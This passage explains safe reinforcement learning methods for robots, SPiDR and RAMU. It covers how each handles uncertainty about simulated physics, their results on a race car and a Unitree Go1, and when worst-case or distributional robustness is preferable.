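SPiDR does this. Each training episode runs in one randomized simulator, as in domain randomization. At every step, the program also computes the next state with several other simulators, sums the variances of their predictions, and adds λ times this sum to the safety cost. If the predictions are identical, the cost is unchanged. Suppose a foot is close to slipping, and half the simulators predict that it will stay still while the other half predict that it will slide at 1 meter per second. The variance is 0.25, so with λ = 2 the safety cost rises by 0.5, and the policy learns to avoid such states even if no fall follows in simulation.

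The accompanying theorem states that the real cost stays within the limit if the penalty is at least the largest difference between the simulated and real next-state distributions, multiplied by a factor for how sensitive future costs are to the state. Nobody knows either quantity in advance, so the method uses disagreement between simulators as a substitute. A suitable λ makes this substitute large enough if the real system is close to the mixture of simulators. But noise-free simulators that all omit the same delay make the same wrong prediction, so the penalty is zero despite the error.

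SPiDR met the safety limit on a real remote-controlled race car and a real Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. Ordinary domain randomization met the limit in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on the real robots. SPiDR's more cautious policy also performed better on the car, because the faster randomized policy often overshot its target. These results are averages over five trials per policy on the car and ten on the Go1.

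Using more simulators adds little time, since they can run in parallel. In three simulated tasks, eight were enough to keep the cost within the limit, and using up to 32 lengthened training only slightly.

*Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Queeney and Benosman, 2023) presents RAMU, a method that needs only one training environment. RAMU creates five altered versions of each recorded change of state, in which every component of the change is up to 20 percent larger or smaller. For example, if a joint moved by 1 degree, it moves by between 0.8 and 1.2 degrees in the altered versions.

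RAMU then ranks the five results from worst to best and averages them, giving worse results more weight. In the main experiments, the weights are about 46, 23, 15, 10 and 6 percent, instead of the 20 percent each in an ordinary average. RAMU does this once for reward, where the worst result is the lowest, and once for safety cost, where the worst is the highest. Queeney and Benosman prove that this is equivalent to maximizing reward and limiting safety cost under worst-case distributions that an adversary picks anew at every state and action.

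The weights for reward and cost can differ, so a designer could use pessimistic weights for safety and equal weights for performance. Queeney and Benosman used the same pessimistic weights for both. RAMU can also combine two incompatible worst cases, such as a floor too slippery for fast progress and too rough for the joints. It never alters a component that didn't move, because it only rescales recorded changes, so it can't represent a push on a robot that is standing still.

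The tests used five simulated tasks with altered physics. A policy met the safety limit if it averaged at most 100 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode. Rewards and costs are relative to those of a policy trained with a safety limit but no robustness.

| Training | Policies that met the limit | Reward | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No robustness | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RAMU, equal weights | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 |
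| RAMU, pessimistic weights | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| Randomization of the tested parameter | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Randomization of another parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Adversary that sometimes replaces actions | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |

Most of RAMU's improvement came from simply including altered transitions, which raised the share of safe policies from 51 to 74 percent. Pessimistic weights added another 6 points. Domain randomization produced the highest reward when it varied the right parameter, but gave almost no protection otherwise.

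*Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (2023) compares RAMU, which trains against the worst distribution over transition models, with a method that trains against the worst single model. The worst-case method met the limit in 87 percent of test environments and RAMU in 80 percent, while RAMU earned slightly more reward. The theory predicts this trade-off, which is mild here.

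On the real Go1, RAMU followed commands in only about 12 percent of trials and fell in the others, whereas SPiDR completed every trial. This comparison comes from the SPiDR paper, which used RAMU's default settings, so better tuning might narrow the gap.

Both methods limit an average cost, so a robot that spends 100 of its 1,000 steps in an unsafe condition still meets RAMU's limit. If a single violation is unacceptable, the designer has to tighten the limit or require it to hold in each simulator separately.

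### Conditions that favor each choice

The severity of a failure matters most, and doubt about p₀ makes caution worthwhile for less severe failures. In the running example, suppose a fall damages the robot, so that the balanced policy's return on the extreme floor is negative instead of 20. If p₀ is exactly right, the cautious policy is better only when that return is below −565. With a KL budget of 0.24, the threshold is about −43. An engineer who can't assign a finite penalty to a failure, for example because people could be hurt, should use the worst case for that failure, ideally as a separate safety limit so that it doesn't also determine walking speed.

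Rough knowledge of the likelihoods is enough to favor a distributional set. An engineer who thinks the share of extreme floors could be anything up to 50 percent needs a budget of about 0.83, and at that budget the balanced policy still scores slightly higher than the cautious one. Optimizing for the worst case makes more sense when the engineer would have to invent p₀, or when the buyer of a single robot wants to know what that robot will do. The worst-case approach also requires a set whose boundary the engineer can justify, since the result may depend on a single simulator at that boundary.

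Drift can eventually exceed the budget. Suppose that each year, worn feet make a tenth of the robots on typical or slippery floors behave as if their floor were extreme. The share of extreme cases rises from 5 percent to about 15, 23 and 31 percent after one, two and three years, and the divergence from p₀ rises to about 0.06, 0.19 and 0.34. A budget of 0.24 therefore covers two years of wear but not three, and the manufacturer should replace the feet or retrain the policy before then. If the physics can change within seconds, as on a floor with wet patches, a step-wise adversary with a limited rate of change fits better than a distribution over fixed simulators, which cannot represent such changes.

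If a controller can adapt on the machine, there is less reason to accept a permanently cautious policy. The earlier robot that tested the floor before choosing a policy gave up only 2 points in the worst case. If it instead uses the cautious policy for its first crossing and identifies the floor on the way, it gives up nothing in the worst case and averages about 87 under p₀ over ten crossings. The robot still needs to detect any later change in the floor before that change makes it fall.
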